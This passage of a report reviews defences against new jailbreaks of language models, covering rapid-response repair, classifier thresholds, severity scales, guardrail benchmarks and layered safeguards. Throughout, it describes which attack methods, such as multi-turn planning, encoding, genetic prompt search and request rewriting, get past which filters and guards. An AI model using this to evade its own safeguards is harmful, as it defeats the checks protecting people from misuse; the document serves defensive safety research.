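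The 85% fall is in all diversions, and some of the earlier ones were correct, so it doesn't exactly measure the fall in false positives. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research content, but gives no miss rate for either. The improvement for users is therefore much better documented than the effect on protection.

In the worked example, retraining the classifier could let a developer narrow the margin without losing much protection. If retraining raised the average score of harmful requests from 4 to 5, the threshold could move from 1 back to 2. The classifier would still miss only 0.1% of familiar attacks and 6.7% of attacks whose scores a new technique lowered by 1.5. False positives would fall from 15.9% to 2.3%. But attacks that looked completely harmless to the classifier would get through 98% of the time instead of 84%.

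That loss could matter more in biology than the example suggests. When the classifier blocked nearly the whole subject, an attacker had to hide that a request was about biology at all. With the narrower classifier, an attacker may only need to make dangerous biology look like ordinary biology, which is probably easier. FAR.AI's failure to break Grok 4.5 in biology, where the service filters out most plain harmful requests, weakly supports this.

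Anthropic still blocks the requests it considers most ambiguous. Questions in virology, toxicology and molecular design go to a weaker model, now Claude Opus 5, and the company says Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. It plans to give researchers access through a separate programme for trusted users.

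## Can defenders repair a safeguard faster than a jailbreak spreads?

Fable 5 came back with a classifier that Anthropic had trained on a technique reported by outsiders. Any developer that runs a model on its own servers can make a repair like this for every user at once, but nobody can do so for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The repair limits the damage if the developer notices and fixes the jailbreak before many people use it. In a burst, the damage also depends on how many of the new techniques a single fix can stop.

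### From first sighting to fix

Suppose someone finds a new way to disguise a request so that a chatbot writes malware. The developer can't repair the safeguard until it learns of the jailbreak. A classifier that is too slow to screen live answers may flag the conversation an hour later, somebody may post the prompt on a forum, or the finder may report it if the developer has a way to receive reports. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that AI companies must give outside researchers effective channels for reporting jailbreaks. It mentions a jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, although FAR.AI had found no universal jailbreak for that model with its fixed attacks.

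Next, the developer's staff confirm the jailbreak by running it again and checking that the answer would help an attacker. They rate how dangerous it is to decide how soon to fix it. One prompt is very little to train on, so they have a language model write many similar ones containing other harmful requests. Then they retrain a classifier, or the model itself, on the enlarged set. Before releasing the update, they test it on harmless requests and on older attacks, because a targeted fix can weaken protection elsewhere, as it did in Tehabsim and colleagues' experiment.

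### Learning from a single example

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, November 2024) tested how much a developer can learn from the first few examples of a jailbreak technique. It proposed repairing safeguards as an alternative to building one that never fails, because outsiders had publicly broken even strong defences within hours of release. The paper is early work on models that are now old.

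Their benchmark includes six jailbreak techniques. One uses a second language model to keep refining the prompt. The others place the request inside another task, persuade the model to change its rules, fill the prompt with examples of compliance, steer a conversation gradually, or encode the request. Each technique has a related variant that the defender never sees, usually the same approach with an extra disguise or a different encoding. The researchers used one set of 100 harmful requests for training and two other sets for testing, so they tested even familiar attacks with new requests.

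The models to protect were GPT-4o and two small open models, from the Llama and Mistral families. Llama Guard 2, an input classifier from Meta, screened the requests. For each observed jailbreak, another language model summarised how the attack worked and then wrote imitations aimed at other harmful requests. The researchers made 1,000 such attempts per technique and gave the results to five repair methods:

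| Method | What changes after a jailbreak | How it did |
|---|---|---|
| Guard fine-tuning | The input classifier trains on the new examples | Best on both seen and unseen variants |
| Regex | A language model writes text patterns that block matching prompts | Strong on seen variants, much weaker on unseen ones |
| Embedding | A simple classifier learns from numerical summaries of the prompts | Lost much of its effect on unseen variants |
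| Guard few-shot | The input classifier's own prompt includes the five most similar examples | Lost less on unseen variants than regex or embedding |
| Defence prompt | The system adds a protective text to each user's message | Sometimes did better on unseen variants than on seen ones |

With one example of each technique, guard fine-tuning cut the average attack success rate by 99.6% for variants the guard had seen and by 93.6% for unseen variants. An attack that used to work half the time would then work about 0.2% of the time in a seen form and about 3% in a related, unseen form. More examples generally improved all the methods.

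The imitations account for much of this. With one observed jailbreak per technique and no imitations, attacks succeeded 12% of the time against the fine-tuned guard, averaged over seen and unseen variants. With the maximum number of imitations, the rate fell to about 1.3%. The researchers had repeated the single jailbreak until both training sets were the same size, so the improvement came from variety rather than extra data. Imitations only about halved the success rate against the regex and embedding defences, and hardly helped the defence prompt. The quality of the imitations mattered less than their number. The success rate against the fine-tuned guard fell by about 40% when a 405-billion-parameter model wrote them instead of an 8-billion-parameter one, but it didn't fall steadily across the model sizes in between.

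All five methods blocked more harmless requests than before, though Peng and colleagues consider the increase acceptable. Guard fine-tuning had the smallest increase, partly because they had set its threshold to keep the refusal rate at its starting level. The test was also easy, because the harmless requests came from WildChat, with any that moderation tools had flagged removed, and the guard had trained on other requests from the same collection. A security tester's ordinary questions would be much easier to confuse with attacks.

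The defender in this benchmark gets an example of each of the six techniques, so the test is a little like a small burst in which every technique has already been caught. The researchers also chose the unseen variants in advance, so nobody tailored attacks to the repaired guard. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how the repair works might design attacks around it. Weekly retraining in Piet and colleagues' study had a similar weakness, since it kept up with familiar jailbreaks but missed most of the automatically generated ones.

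The benchmark also measures how many examples a repair needs, not how much time it takes. It assumes that the developer can recognise a harmful answer some time after the model has given it. A result of 99.6% after one example is very encouraging if that example turns up on the first day, but an equally effective repair is much less useful if the example turns up in the sixth week.

### Noticing a technique before anyone reports it

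In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tried to automate the detection of new jailbreaks. They had worked with Transurban, a toll-road company whose customer-service assistant runs on a language model. Transurban's engineers had found that existing guardrails were too static to keep up with new attacks.

The researchers first tested the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard on 100 unsafe requests, each written in plain English and then disguised in three ways. The guard blocked 72% of the requests in plain English, 50% of those inside a role-play template, 20% of those hidden in program code and 12% of those in a standard text encoding. With only 100 requests per disguise, the difference between 20% and 12% is not very reliable, but the fall from 72% clearly is. The test didn't check whether a language model behind the guard would have answered, so some of the missed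 prompts may not have led to harmful answers.

AdaptiveGuard is a much smaller classifier, with 137 million parameters. Besides judging whether a prompt is safe, it measures how unlike its training data the prompt is. It turns the prompt into a list of numbers *f*, and compares that list with the average μ for safe prompts and the average for unsafe ones:

distance = √((*f* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − μ))

Σ describes how the numbers usually vary, so the formula gives more weight to unusual differences. Suppose one number typically varies by 1 and another, unrelated to it, by 10. A prompt that differs from the average by 3 on the first number has a distance of 3, but the same difference on the second gives a distance of only 0.3. If a prompt is far from both averages, the guard treats it as a new kind of input and updates a small part of itself.

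In tests, this caught 95.5% of the unfamiliar jailbreaks, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged really were unfamiliar jailbreaks. It helped that the guard's training included a separate set of jailbreaks as examples of unusual input. The guard then took a median of two update steps (range 2 to 38) to reach its best blocking rate against each new wave of attacks. When Yang and colleagues updated Llama Guard in the same way, it took a median of four steps and a maximum of 44. These step counts measure how soon each guard stopped improving, not how many attacks it blocked by then.

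Updating AdaptiveGuard did little harm to its performance on familiar prompts. Its F1 score on them, which combines the share of unsafe prompts caught with the share of blocks that are correct, changed by only about 0.4% during the updates. After the last update, its median score was 85%, compared with 80% for Llama Guard.

An automatic update is riskier on a public chatbot, where most unusual messages are not attacks. If Yang and colleagues' test had equal numbers of jailbreaks and familiar prompts, their figures imply that the guard wrongly flags about 3.2% of the familiar ones. In a million messages with 1,000 jailbreaks, it would flag 955 of the jailbreaks and about 31,500 other messages. A guard trained to treat all of these as attacks would soon block many ordinary users, and someone could deliberately make this worse by sending it strange but harmless text. Having people check the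 flagged prompts would prevent most of that but slow the repair.

### Why red teams misjudge daily patches

Red-teamers work much faster than most attackers would, which makes it hard to test how much regular repairs help. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for a hypothetical developer. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. This one concerns novices, people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who would need more than two weeks of work to cause large-scale harm.

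The hypothetical developer retrains its model and classifiers every 24 hours on newly found jailbreaks, which it collects from its output classifiers, the internet and a bounty programme. It also buys jailbreaks on black markets if the price falls to what a novice might pay.

Clymer and colleagues measure protection in time. Someone who needs *r* answers and can use *Q* a day would take *r*/*Q* days without safeguards. Safeguards add *E*(*r*), the time spent getting past them:

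total time = *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)

Suppose a novice needs 60 answers and can use three a day, so the work would take 20 days. Each jailbreak takes five days to find, and the developer patches it a day later. The novice gets three answers from each one and so needs 20 jailbreaks. Finding them adds 100 days, for a total of 120.

A red-teamer is only trying to collect the answers, not use them. After five days of searching, they can get all 60 in one afternoon, before the next patch. By that measure, *E*(*r*) is five days and the total is 25, so daily patching seems to add nothing.

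The proposed correction is to patch more often during the test, after every three successful answers or every 24 hours. The red-teamer then has to get past as many patches per answer as the novice would. The limit of three rests on an assumed expert judgement that novices gain nothing extra from more than three answers a day. If they do gain from more, the test overstates how many jailbreaks they need. Someone who could use 60 answers at once would need one jailbreak in real life but twenty in the test.

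The corrected test could still make the safeguard look stronger than it is, because the developer grades the red team's answers and therefore knows about every success. A real attacker who tells nobody might keep using the same jailbreak for weeks. The result also depends on the quality of the patches. If a patch blocks only one wording, the novice may find the next jailbreak in five minutes instead of five days.

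If the estimated risk is heading above the limit, the developer in the safety case has a month to improve the safeguards or, as a last resort, restrict access to the model. Clymer and colleagues tested whether a month is short enough by simulating a universal jailbreak that suddenly removes all protection. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to cross the limit, because novices need time to use the model's help. They call the simulation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They also assume that the jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers, though a famous one probably would.

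### Ten techniques and one repair a day

A developer that can easily handle one new technique a day may still fall behind in a burst. Suppose it completes one repair a day, and count a technique-day for every day that a technique works. If ten techniques arrive a day apart, each one works for a day, and the total exposure is 10 technique-days. If all ten arrive on the same morning, the first works for one day, the second for two and the last for ten:

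1 + 2 + 3 + … + 10 = 55

The number of techniques and the speed of repair are the same in both cases, but the burst causes more than five times as much exposure.

A burst causes less exposure when each repair covers a whole family of techniques. If each repair stops five related techniques, the developer needs only two repairs for all ten. Five techniques work for one day and the other five for two days, so the burst causes 5 + 10 = 15 technique-days. Peng and colleagues' results on unseen variants give some reason to expect such coverage, at least for closely related techniques, but developers can't count on it if the ten techniques have nothing in common.

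The developer could also fix all ten in one larger update. If that took three days, the exposure would be 30 technique-days, fewer than the 55 from separate repairs. The larger update reduces exposure only if it takes less than five and a half days, and the developer can't know in advance whether it will if the techniques are poorly understood.

Technique-days don't measure how many people use each technique. If ten people use a jailbreak on its first day and the number doubles daily, a repair at the end of the first day comes after 10 uses, at the end of the fifth day after 310, and at the end of the tenth after 10,230. If all ten techniques spread this way, the last one in the queue accounts for about half of all uses.

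The 2023 jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues tracked took about three weeks to reach other websites, so daily repairs would have been fast enough for a developer watching Reddit and Discord. But a technique posted to a community of thousands can have many users before it appears anywhere else. Nobody seems to have published similar measurements for recent years.

### Deciding what to fix first

The order of repairs matters when several techniques are waiting to be fixed. Suppose one of the ten techniques does 10 units of harm per day and each of the others does 1. If the developer fixes the most harmful one first, the total harm is 10 + (2 + 3 + … + 10) = 64 units. If the developer fixes it last, the total is 45 + 100 = 145 units.

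Two organisations have proposed scales for making this decision, both limited to cybersecurity. Anthropic published a draft in July 2026 with five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), where CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity. The Frontier Model Forum followed in November with version 1.0 of its own framework, which according to Kumari, in *Explained*, should help organisations to identify the most serious weaknesses and prioritise fixes. Tom's Hardware calls the two strikingly similar. They ask the same four questions:

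| Question | Anthropic's draft | The Forum's version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| What does an attacker gain beyond existing tools? | From nothing to output at the level of an expert in the field | From nothing to roughly what a model without safeguards could do |
| How many kinds of attack does it work for? | Lowest score if it works on a single vulnerability | Lowest score if it works for one action or target |
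| How easily can someone put it to use? | Higher if the model does more of the work and the user needs less skill with language models | From constant steering by an expert to an automated attack by a novice |
| How easily can someone find it? | From months of specialist work, or a secret kept by a trusted reporter, to public knowledge | From heavy spending or special access to something anyone can look up |

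Anthropic adds up the scores on the four questions, and the sum determines the level. If the jailbreak gives an attacker nothing new, the scoring stops and the result is CJS-0. Otherwise, reviewers may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They may raise it, for example, if the jailbreak has exposed a serious flaw in widely used software, has no foreseeable fix, or becomes worse in combination with other open findings. Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below.

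The Forum scores each question from zero to three. The first two scores make up a jailbreak's severity and the other two its likelihood, and the framework combines severity and likelihood into a rating from low to critical. The attacker's gain also sets a minimum and maximum for the rest. A zero means that the company should handle the jailbreak through its usual procedures, not that the jailbreak is harmless. The Forum is taking comments on the scale until 21 December and advises against relying on it before then.

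*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour for many kinds of attack rates CJS-4, while getting the model to reproduce a simple database attack from common tutorials rates CJS-0. In another example, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a flaw in logging software that became public in December 2021. This would have been serious when no other tool could find the flaw, but it now rates CJS-0 because every scanner detects it.

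Measuring jailbreaks against existing tools keeps developers from rushing to fix ones that help nobody. But people can disagree about what other tools can do, and the developer may make the comparison itself. If Anthropic is right that other models could match what Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5, that finding would presumably be rated CJS-0, even though it led the US government to have the model withdrawn.

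A score can also change much faster than a developer can finish a repair. A technique known only to one trusted researcher gets the lowest mark for ease of discovery, but it gets the highest as soon as somebody posts it online. During a burst, staff would have to keep re-rating the jailbreaks still awaiting repair.

The best order for repairs depends on how long each one takes as well as how severe the jailbreak is. Suppose one jailbreak causes 8 units of harm a day and takes four days to fix, while another causes 3 and takes one day. Fixing the worse one first results in 8 × 4 + 3 × 5 = 47 units of harm, and fixing the lesser one first results in 3 × 1 + 8 × 5 = 43. The quick repair should go first because it removes more harm per day of work. If the gap in severity were larger, such as 30 units against 3, the worse one should go first. Neither scale scores repair time directly, though Anthropic's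 reviewers can raise the level of a jailbreak that will take long to patch.

### Harm before anyone notices

Repairing a safeguard cannot undo an answer the model has already given. Peng and colleagues say that relying on repair alone may be inadequate if a single answer can directly cause substantial harm, and Clymer and colleagues likewise leave such fast harms as an open problem. Repair works much better against attacks that require prolonged use of the model. Suppose a developer needs five days to notice a jailbreak and one more to fix it, and the jailbreak yields three answers a day. An attacker who needs one answer gets it on the first day, but a novice who needs 60 has only 18 when the jailbreak stops working and has to look for another.

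Developers may get some warning if people try a new jailbreak on something trivial, such as making the model swear, before anyone uses it for something dangerous. Peng and colleagues list this as one of the factors that determine whether repair can work. It also helps if most people who discover jailbreaks mean no harm but use techniques similar to those of malicious attackers. Developers get neither kind of warning from an attacker who finds a technique alone, uses it rarely and never shares it.

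Slow detection also limits how much faster repairs can help in a burst. If the ten techniques in the queue each go unnoticed for five days, the delay adds 50 technique-days to the 55 that accumulate during repairs. Instant repairs would eliminate the 55 but not the 50.

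## How do the approaches compare, alone and in combination?

Most results so far come from researchers who tested one kind of safeguard on models and attacks they chose themselves. Comparing these results is risky, because a weak set of attacks makes any safeguard look good. A few studies have tested several safeguards in the same way, and one of them also attacked seven safeguards stacked in one system.

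### Nine guardrails, nine attacks

*Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested nine guardrails, four of them in two versions, for a total of 13 variants. It used nine attacks, including handwritten jailbreaks, automated searches, translations and conversations that build up gradually. An attack counted as successful only if GPT-4o gave the answer the highest of five harm scores.

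Without a guardrail, attacks on Llama-3-8B succeeded 23.7% of the time. The best guardrail, a version of GuardReasoner that reasons step by step about a request before the model sees it, cut that to 13.5%. On Vicuna-13B, the same guardrail cut the average success rate from 64.9% to 15.6%.

With GuardReasoner protecting Vicuna, most of the jailbreaks that still succeeded came from X-Teaming, an attack in which several language models plan a conversation together and revise it as they go. X-Teaming succeeded 96% of the time on unprotected Vicuna and 94% with GuardReasoner in place. GuardReasoner cut the average success rate of the other eight attacks from 58% to 6%. No guardrail brought X-Teaming's success rate below 90% on Vicuna, and only one brought it below 85% on Llama.

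A guardrail can make attacks more successful. SmoothLLM sends the model several scrambled copies of a prompt and follows the majority of the answers. On Llama, it raised the average attack success rate from 23.7% to 30.3%. One conversational attack accounts for the whole increase, as its success rate rose from 23% to 89%.

Most guardrails added no more than about half a second to each answer, though GuardReasoner was among the slowest and used the most memory. False positives varied more. One version of a guardrail called SelfDefend blocked 22.1% of harmless prompts that sound toxic. Another guardrail, WildGuard, blocked more than 10% of them when it read only the request, but less than 5% when it also read the answer, which requires waiting for the model to finish.

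Wang, Ji and colleagues also rank the guardrails by a score that gives equal weight to attack success, delay, memory, false positives and the share of attacks that pass the guardrail. Prompt Guard, a small, fast classifier from Meta, comes first, and the version of GuardReasoner with the lowest attack success comes last. Prompt Guard caught all 1,000 handwritten jailbreaks, which came from Shen and colleagues' old public collection, but on Llama it let through at least 94% of the prompts from five of the other eight attacks. The ranking is therefore a poor guide for a developer preparing for a burst of new jailbreaks.

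### Five defences at different points

Xu and colleagues propose a framework called Security Cube, which has separate measures for attacks, defences and the judges that score them. For a defence, the framework covers its effect on attacks, its computing cost and any loss of ability on ordinary tasks. If an attack succeeds at rate α without the defence and α′ with it, then

defence success rate = (α − α′)/α

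A defence that cuts an attack from 50% to 10% scores 80%, and so does one that cuts an attack from 5% to 1%.

They tested five defences against 13 attacks on two open models. The averages below give each attack equal weight.

| Defence | How it works | Average on Mistral-7B | Average on Llama-3-8B | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden State Guard | Reads internal activations and blocks suspicious prompts | 88% | 92% | 3.2 s |
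| CircuitBreaker | Trains the model to disrupt harmful answers | 71% | 77% | 0.2 s |
| LlamaGuard | A separate model screens the request | 69% | 58% | 0.8 s |
| Aligner | A second model rewrites the answer | 45% | 39% | 29.7 s |
| SelfReminder | Adds safety instructions to the system prompt | 31% | 91% | 1.4 s |

Hidden State Guard cut successes by at least 96% for 11 of the 13 attacks on both models. It did much worse against an attack that builds gradually over a conversation and against translated requests. On Mistral, CircuitBreaker was better at stopping both, by 63% to 32% for the conversation and 86% to 20% for the translations. The two defences might therefore work well together, but Xu and colleagues leave combinations to future research.

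SelfReminder relies on the model's own safety training, which probably explains the large difference between its two averages. It would be a reasonable choice for Llama but a poor one for Mistral.

Most of the defences hardly affected the models' ordinary abilities, but the tests were mainly mathematics and logic questions. Few such questions look dangerous, so the results are little help in estimating how often a defence would block legitimate questions from a chemist or a security tester.

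The two comparisons also disagree with each other. Both tested Llama Guard as an input filter on Llama-3-8B against an attack that splits up a request and one that translates it. Xu and colleagues found that the filter cut the success of these attacks by 67% and 72%, respectively. Wang, Ji and colleagues found that it had no effect on either. The studies may have used different versions of the filter, and they set up and judged the attacks differently. Scores for different safeguards therefore can't safely be compared across studies.

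### Counting attempts fairly

Such disagreements arise partly because researchers count success differently. Some report the average over all attempts, while others count a request as jailbroken if any attempt works. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, count any success within a fixed number of queries and set the same limit for all attacks of the same type. When they sent undisguised harmful requests to Vicuna, 58% succeeded within 5 tries and 98% within 80.

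Luo and Han tested 19 attacks and 15 defences, and found that no single defence was best in every case. Well-chosen combinations of input filters, prompt changes and output filters gave substantial protection and made the model's ordinary answers only slightly worse. The study does not cover training or rapid response. Luo and Han chose the combinations by how well they did against five representative single-message attacks, so the good results may not carry over to an attack unlike those five.

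### When layers miss the same attacks

Suppose two safeguards each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. If the misses are correlated, the joint rate is

joint miss rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. With ρ = 0.5, the joint rate is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%. An attack that has passed the first safeguard then has a 55% chance of passing the second, instead of 10%. The second safeguard is still worth something, since it cuts the misses almost in half, but a developer who assumed independence would have expected it to cut them by nine tenths.

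Two safeguards can fail together because they learned from the same examples or because some attacks are stronger than others. Wang, Ji and colleagues' results allow a check of the second explanation. GuardReasoner let through 28.0% of attacks on Llama, and 23.7% succeeded against Llama alone. Multiplying these rates predicts that 6.6% of attacks would beat both, about half the measured 13.5%. Multiplying the rates separately for each of the nine attack methods and then averaging the products gives 12.4%, close to the measured rate. So the guardrail and the model seem to fail together mainly because the same method, X-Teaming, beats both. This check is rough because some of the methods adapted to the guardrail.

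This matters for bursts because the usual average covers a mix of strong and weak attacks. If a burst consists entirely of techniques like X-Teaming, both layers will fail almost every time, even if their failures look independent within each kind of attack.

### Seven safeguards and two attackers

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) measured joint failure directly. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, alone and together, and tried to get it to answer 100 harmful requests.

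Alotaibi and Ahmed used two attack programs, each set up with information about which safeguard it faced. One is a genetic search that keeps the most successful prompts and recombines the stock sentences that surround the request. The other is a language model that reads each reply and rewrites its own prompt. The median number of candidate prompts evaluated per request was 720 for the genetic search and 24 for the language model. They ran each attack three times, for 300 attempts per safeguard.

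| Safeguard | Success of genetic search | Success of rewriting attacker | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Filter for improbable text | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Filter for odd strings of characters | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Probe on an early layer of the model | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Probe on a middle layer | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| System prompt that encourages refusal | 75% | 7% | 39% |
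| Majority vote over scrambled prompts | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Guard model that reads request and answer | 3% | 19% | 26% |

The guard model was the only safeguard that helped much against the genetic search. A developer who ran only this test could reasonably drop the others.

The rewriting attacker succeeded against the guard model about six times as often as the genetic search (19.3% compared with 3.0%), even though it had far fewer tries. After looking at the prompts, Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest that the guard model flags the genetic search's stock sentences as signs of a jailbreak, whereas the rewriting attacker changes the request itself into something the guard model classifies as harmless. In 55 of the 64 cases where at least one attack got past the guard model, only the rewriting attacker succeeded.

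The rewriting attacker's attempts fail 81% of the time against the guard model and 78% of the time with no safeguard, a difference so small that it could easily be chance. The 81% failure rate is therefore weak evidence for Alotaibi and Ahmed's claim that the guard model is still useful.

The system prompt, by contrast, did nothing against the genetic search but cut the rewriting attacker's success from 22% to 7%, the best result in that column. It also made the model refuse 39% of harmless prompts, and an attacker with more than 24 tries might have found a way around it. A developer would therefore choose different layers depending on which attack they tested, and neither ranking predicts how well the layers would stop a third kind of attack. Before dropping a layer as useless, a developer should test it against attacks that work in different ways.

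Other results in the study support this. The filter for improbable text blocked every prompt that ended in a machine-generated string of characters and none of the genetic search's fluent prompts. The probe on a middle layer blocked 89% of plain harmful requests but none of the prompts the search had adapted to it. Like the probe, Hidden State Guard, the most successful defence in Xu and colleagues' tests, reads activations. It is a different and larger detector, so it may hold up better, but Xu and colleagues say that defences of this type still need testing against attackers who adapt to them.

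### Shared weaknesses or easy requests?

Alotaibi and Ahmed asked whether pairs of safeguards fail on the same harmful requests. Under the genetic search, correlations within pairs that excluded the guard model ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, which looks like strong evidence of shared weaknesses.

The researchers then ran the same attack repeatedly on the model with no safeguard, and the results of those runs correlated at 0.62 on average. No pair of safeguards had a correlation clearly above that level, so the correlations between safeguards may reflect little more than some requests being easier to get answered than others. When the researchers controlled for how often each request succeeded without a safeguard, the average correlation between safeguards fell by 71%. On Llama-2-7B, which refuses far more readily, it fell by only 34%, and the attack succeeded too rarely to compare pairs reliably.

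A high correlation between two safeguards isn't, on its own, a good reason to replace one of them. Their failures are still correlated, whatever the cause, so a developer can't treat them as independent.

All the safeguards also received the same 800 attack prompts. Two blocked none, two others blocked 7 and 30, and the guard model blocked 786. Using a filter and a probe that work in completely different ways adds no protection if neither blocks anything.

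### What the full stack added

Finally, Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the safeguards as one system, in which any layer can block a request or answer. With the guard model left out, 57.3% of attacks on the other six layers succeeded. The best of those layers allowed 64.7% on its own, so adding the other five lowered the success rate by only about seven percentage points. Multiplying the six layers' individual success rates, as if the layers failed independently, would have predicted 14%. Counting only the requests that beat every layer when each was attacked alone gives 47%.

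Attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against the full stack, which includes the guard model, and 3.0% of the time against the guard model alone. That difference is too small for the study to detect reliably. The study reports the rewriting attacker's results only for single safeguards. The guard model was weaker against that attacker, and the full stack could be too.

The effect on ordinary users was much clearer. The full stack refused 83 of 100 harmless prompts, compared with 26 for the guard model alone. The 83 included 23 that no layer refused on its own. The layers interfere with one another because the system prompt changes how the model answers and the majority vote changes its input. On a separate set of 400 harmless prompts that sound harmful, the stack refused 398.

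These are small models from 2023 with research-grade safeguards, and they refuse too often for a commercial chatbot. Anthropic's two-stage classifier refused about 0.05% of real traffic. Much of the difference probably comes from the harder test prompts, but it also matters that any of the seven layers can refuse a request alone, so their false positives add up. Anthropic's first check can't refuse a request by itself.

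### The four approaches side by side

None of these comparisons includes all four ways of preparing for new jailbreaks, so the table below draws on separate experiments from earlier sections. "Measured" means an experiment tested the point, often on small or old models. "Inferred" means the point follows from how the approach works or from a calculation. The percentages show how each approach's protection changes with the kind of attack, but they come from different attacks and judges, so they can't be used to rank the approaches.

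| | Coverage of known attacks | Adversarial training | Safety margin | Rapid response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks | Success fell from 71% to 1.7% (measured) | 5.9% success for the attack used in training (measured) | Misses fall from 2.3% to 0.1% in the worked example (inferred) | Success fell by 99.6% after one example (measured) |
| Close relatives | Success fell from 66% to 14% on outside jailbreaks (measured) | 1.9% to 6.3% success for four attacks outside the training list (measured) | Detection of one family that scored just below the threshold rose from 11% to 100% (measured) | Success fell by 93.6% (measured) |
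| Unrelated novelties | No help against personas after training on a rewording method (measured) | 56% or 98% success for past-tense requests, depending on the judge (measured) | Little help if the request looks harmless (inferred) | None until somebody notices the technique (inferred) |
| Computing | Up to 1.4 million answers to judge in one automated run (inferred) | 128 processor hours for a small model, far less with some methods (measured) | Almost none to move a threshold (inferred) | About 1,000 attempted imitations per technique, plus retraining (measured) |
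| Staff time | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Delay | None to answers (inferred) | 12% to 18% more time per token if the model reasons first (measured) | None, unless another model takes over (inferred) | None to answers (inferred); time to notice a technique (unknown) |
| Harmless requests blocked | 1.6% of lookalikes, or 54% without harmless training examples (measured) | 0.2% of ordinary requests in one test (measured) | A rise from 5.4% to 7.6% in one test (measured); rate for Fable 5 (unknown) | A small rise on easy requests (measured) |

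The row for staff time is empty because the experiments report computing costs and error rates but not how many people did the work. For a company facing ten new techniques in a week, staff may well be the scarcest resource.

The approaches also act at different times, which affects how well they combine. Coverage, adversarial training and a safety margin reduce the number of techniques that work on the first day, while rapid response shortens how long the rest keep working. Suppose ten new techniques appear at once and each working technique yields 100 harmful answers a day. If prevention blocks nine of the ten and nobody repairs the safeguard for 30 days, attackers get 1 × 100 × 30 = 3,000 answers. If prevention blocks none, but repairs stop every technique after three days, they get 10 × 100 × 3 = 3,000. With both, they get 1 × 100 × 3 = 300.

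That tenfold improvement holds only if the remaining technique is as easy to notice as the others. A technique that gets past a classifier because it looks harmless could get past the monitoring system for the same reason, so prevention and repair can fail together, just as two filters can. If the developer takes 20 days to notice and fix such a technique, attackers get 2,000 answers, and adding repair to prevention removes only a third of the harm.

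### Testing all four against one burst

No published experiment seems to have tested all four approaches against the same burst. Such an experiment would need one model, one basic classifier and a supply of techniques that the people building the defences have never seen. Since public techniques may already be in a model's training data, the best source would be unpublished reports from bug bounties.

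Each of the four approaches can be present or absent, which makes 16 versions of the system. Every team would get the same computing budget and number of staff hours, and would have to record how it used them. The testers would compare the versions at several false-positive rates, using real borderline requests from people such as nurses and security engineers. A single fixed rate would put the safety margin at a disadvantage, because it works by accepting more false positives.

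The testers would then release the hidden techniques to some copies of each system all on one day, and to other copies spread over several weeks. Comparing the results would show how much harm the clustering itself causes. Some bursts should consist of variants of known attacks, and others of techniques that share a mechanism absent from the training data.

The test would have to mix unlabeled attacks into ordinary traffic so that the rapid-response team has to find them. Otherwise it would leave out the time the team takes to detect an attack, which may be the delay that matters most. Attackers should be free to adapt to each complete system, using at least two methods that work differently. The testers should repeat the attacks on the unprotected model to see how much the results vary by chance.

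The main result would be the number of useful harmful answers that attackers obtain over, say, 30 days. The testers should also report how many techniques work on the first day and how long each keeps working, because two systems with the same total could differ on both.

The hardest part of comparing systems may be finding enough techniques, since the sample size is the number of techniques, not the number of prompts. If 30% of new techniques get past one system and 10% get past another, an experiment with separate samples would need about 60 techniques for each system to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Using the same techniques on every system could reduce that number. But even FAR.AI's large toolkit had only 23 core strategies, and all of its public ones would be unsuitable for testing how systems handle new techniques.
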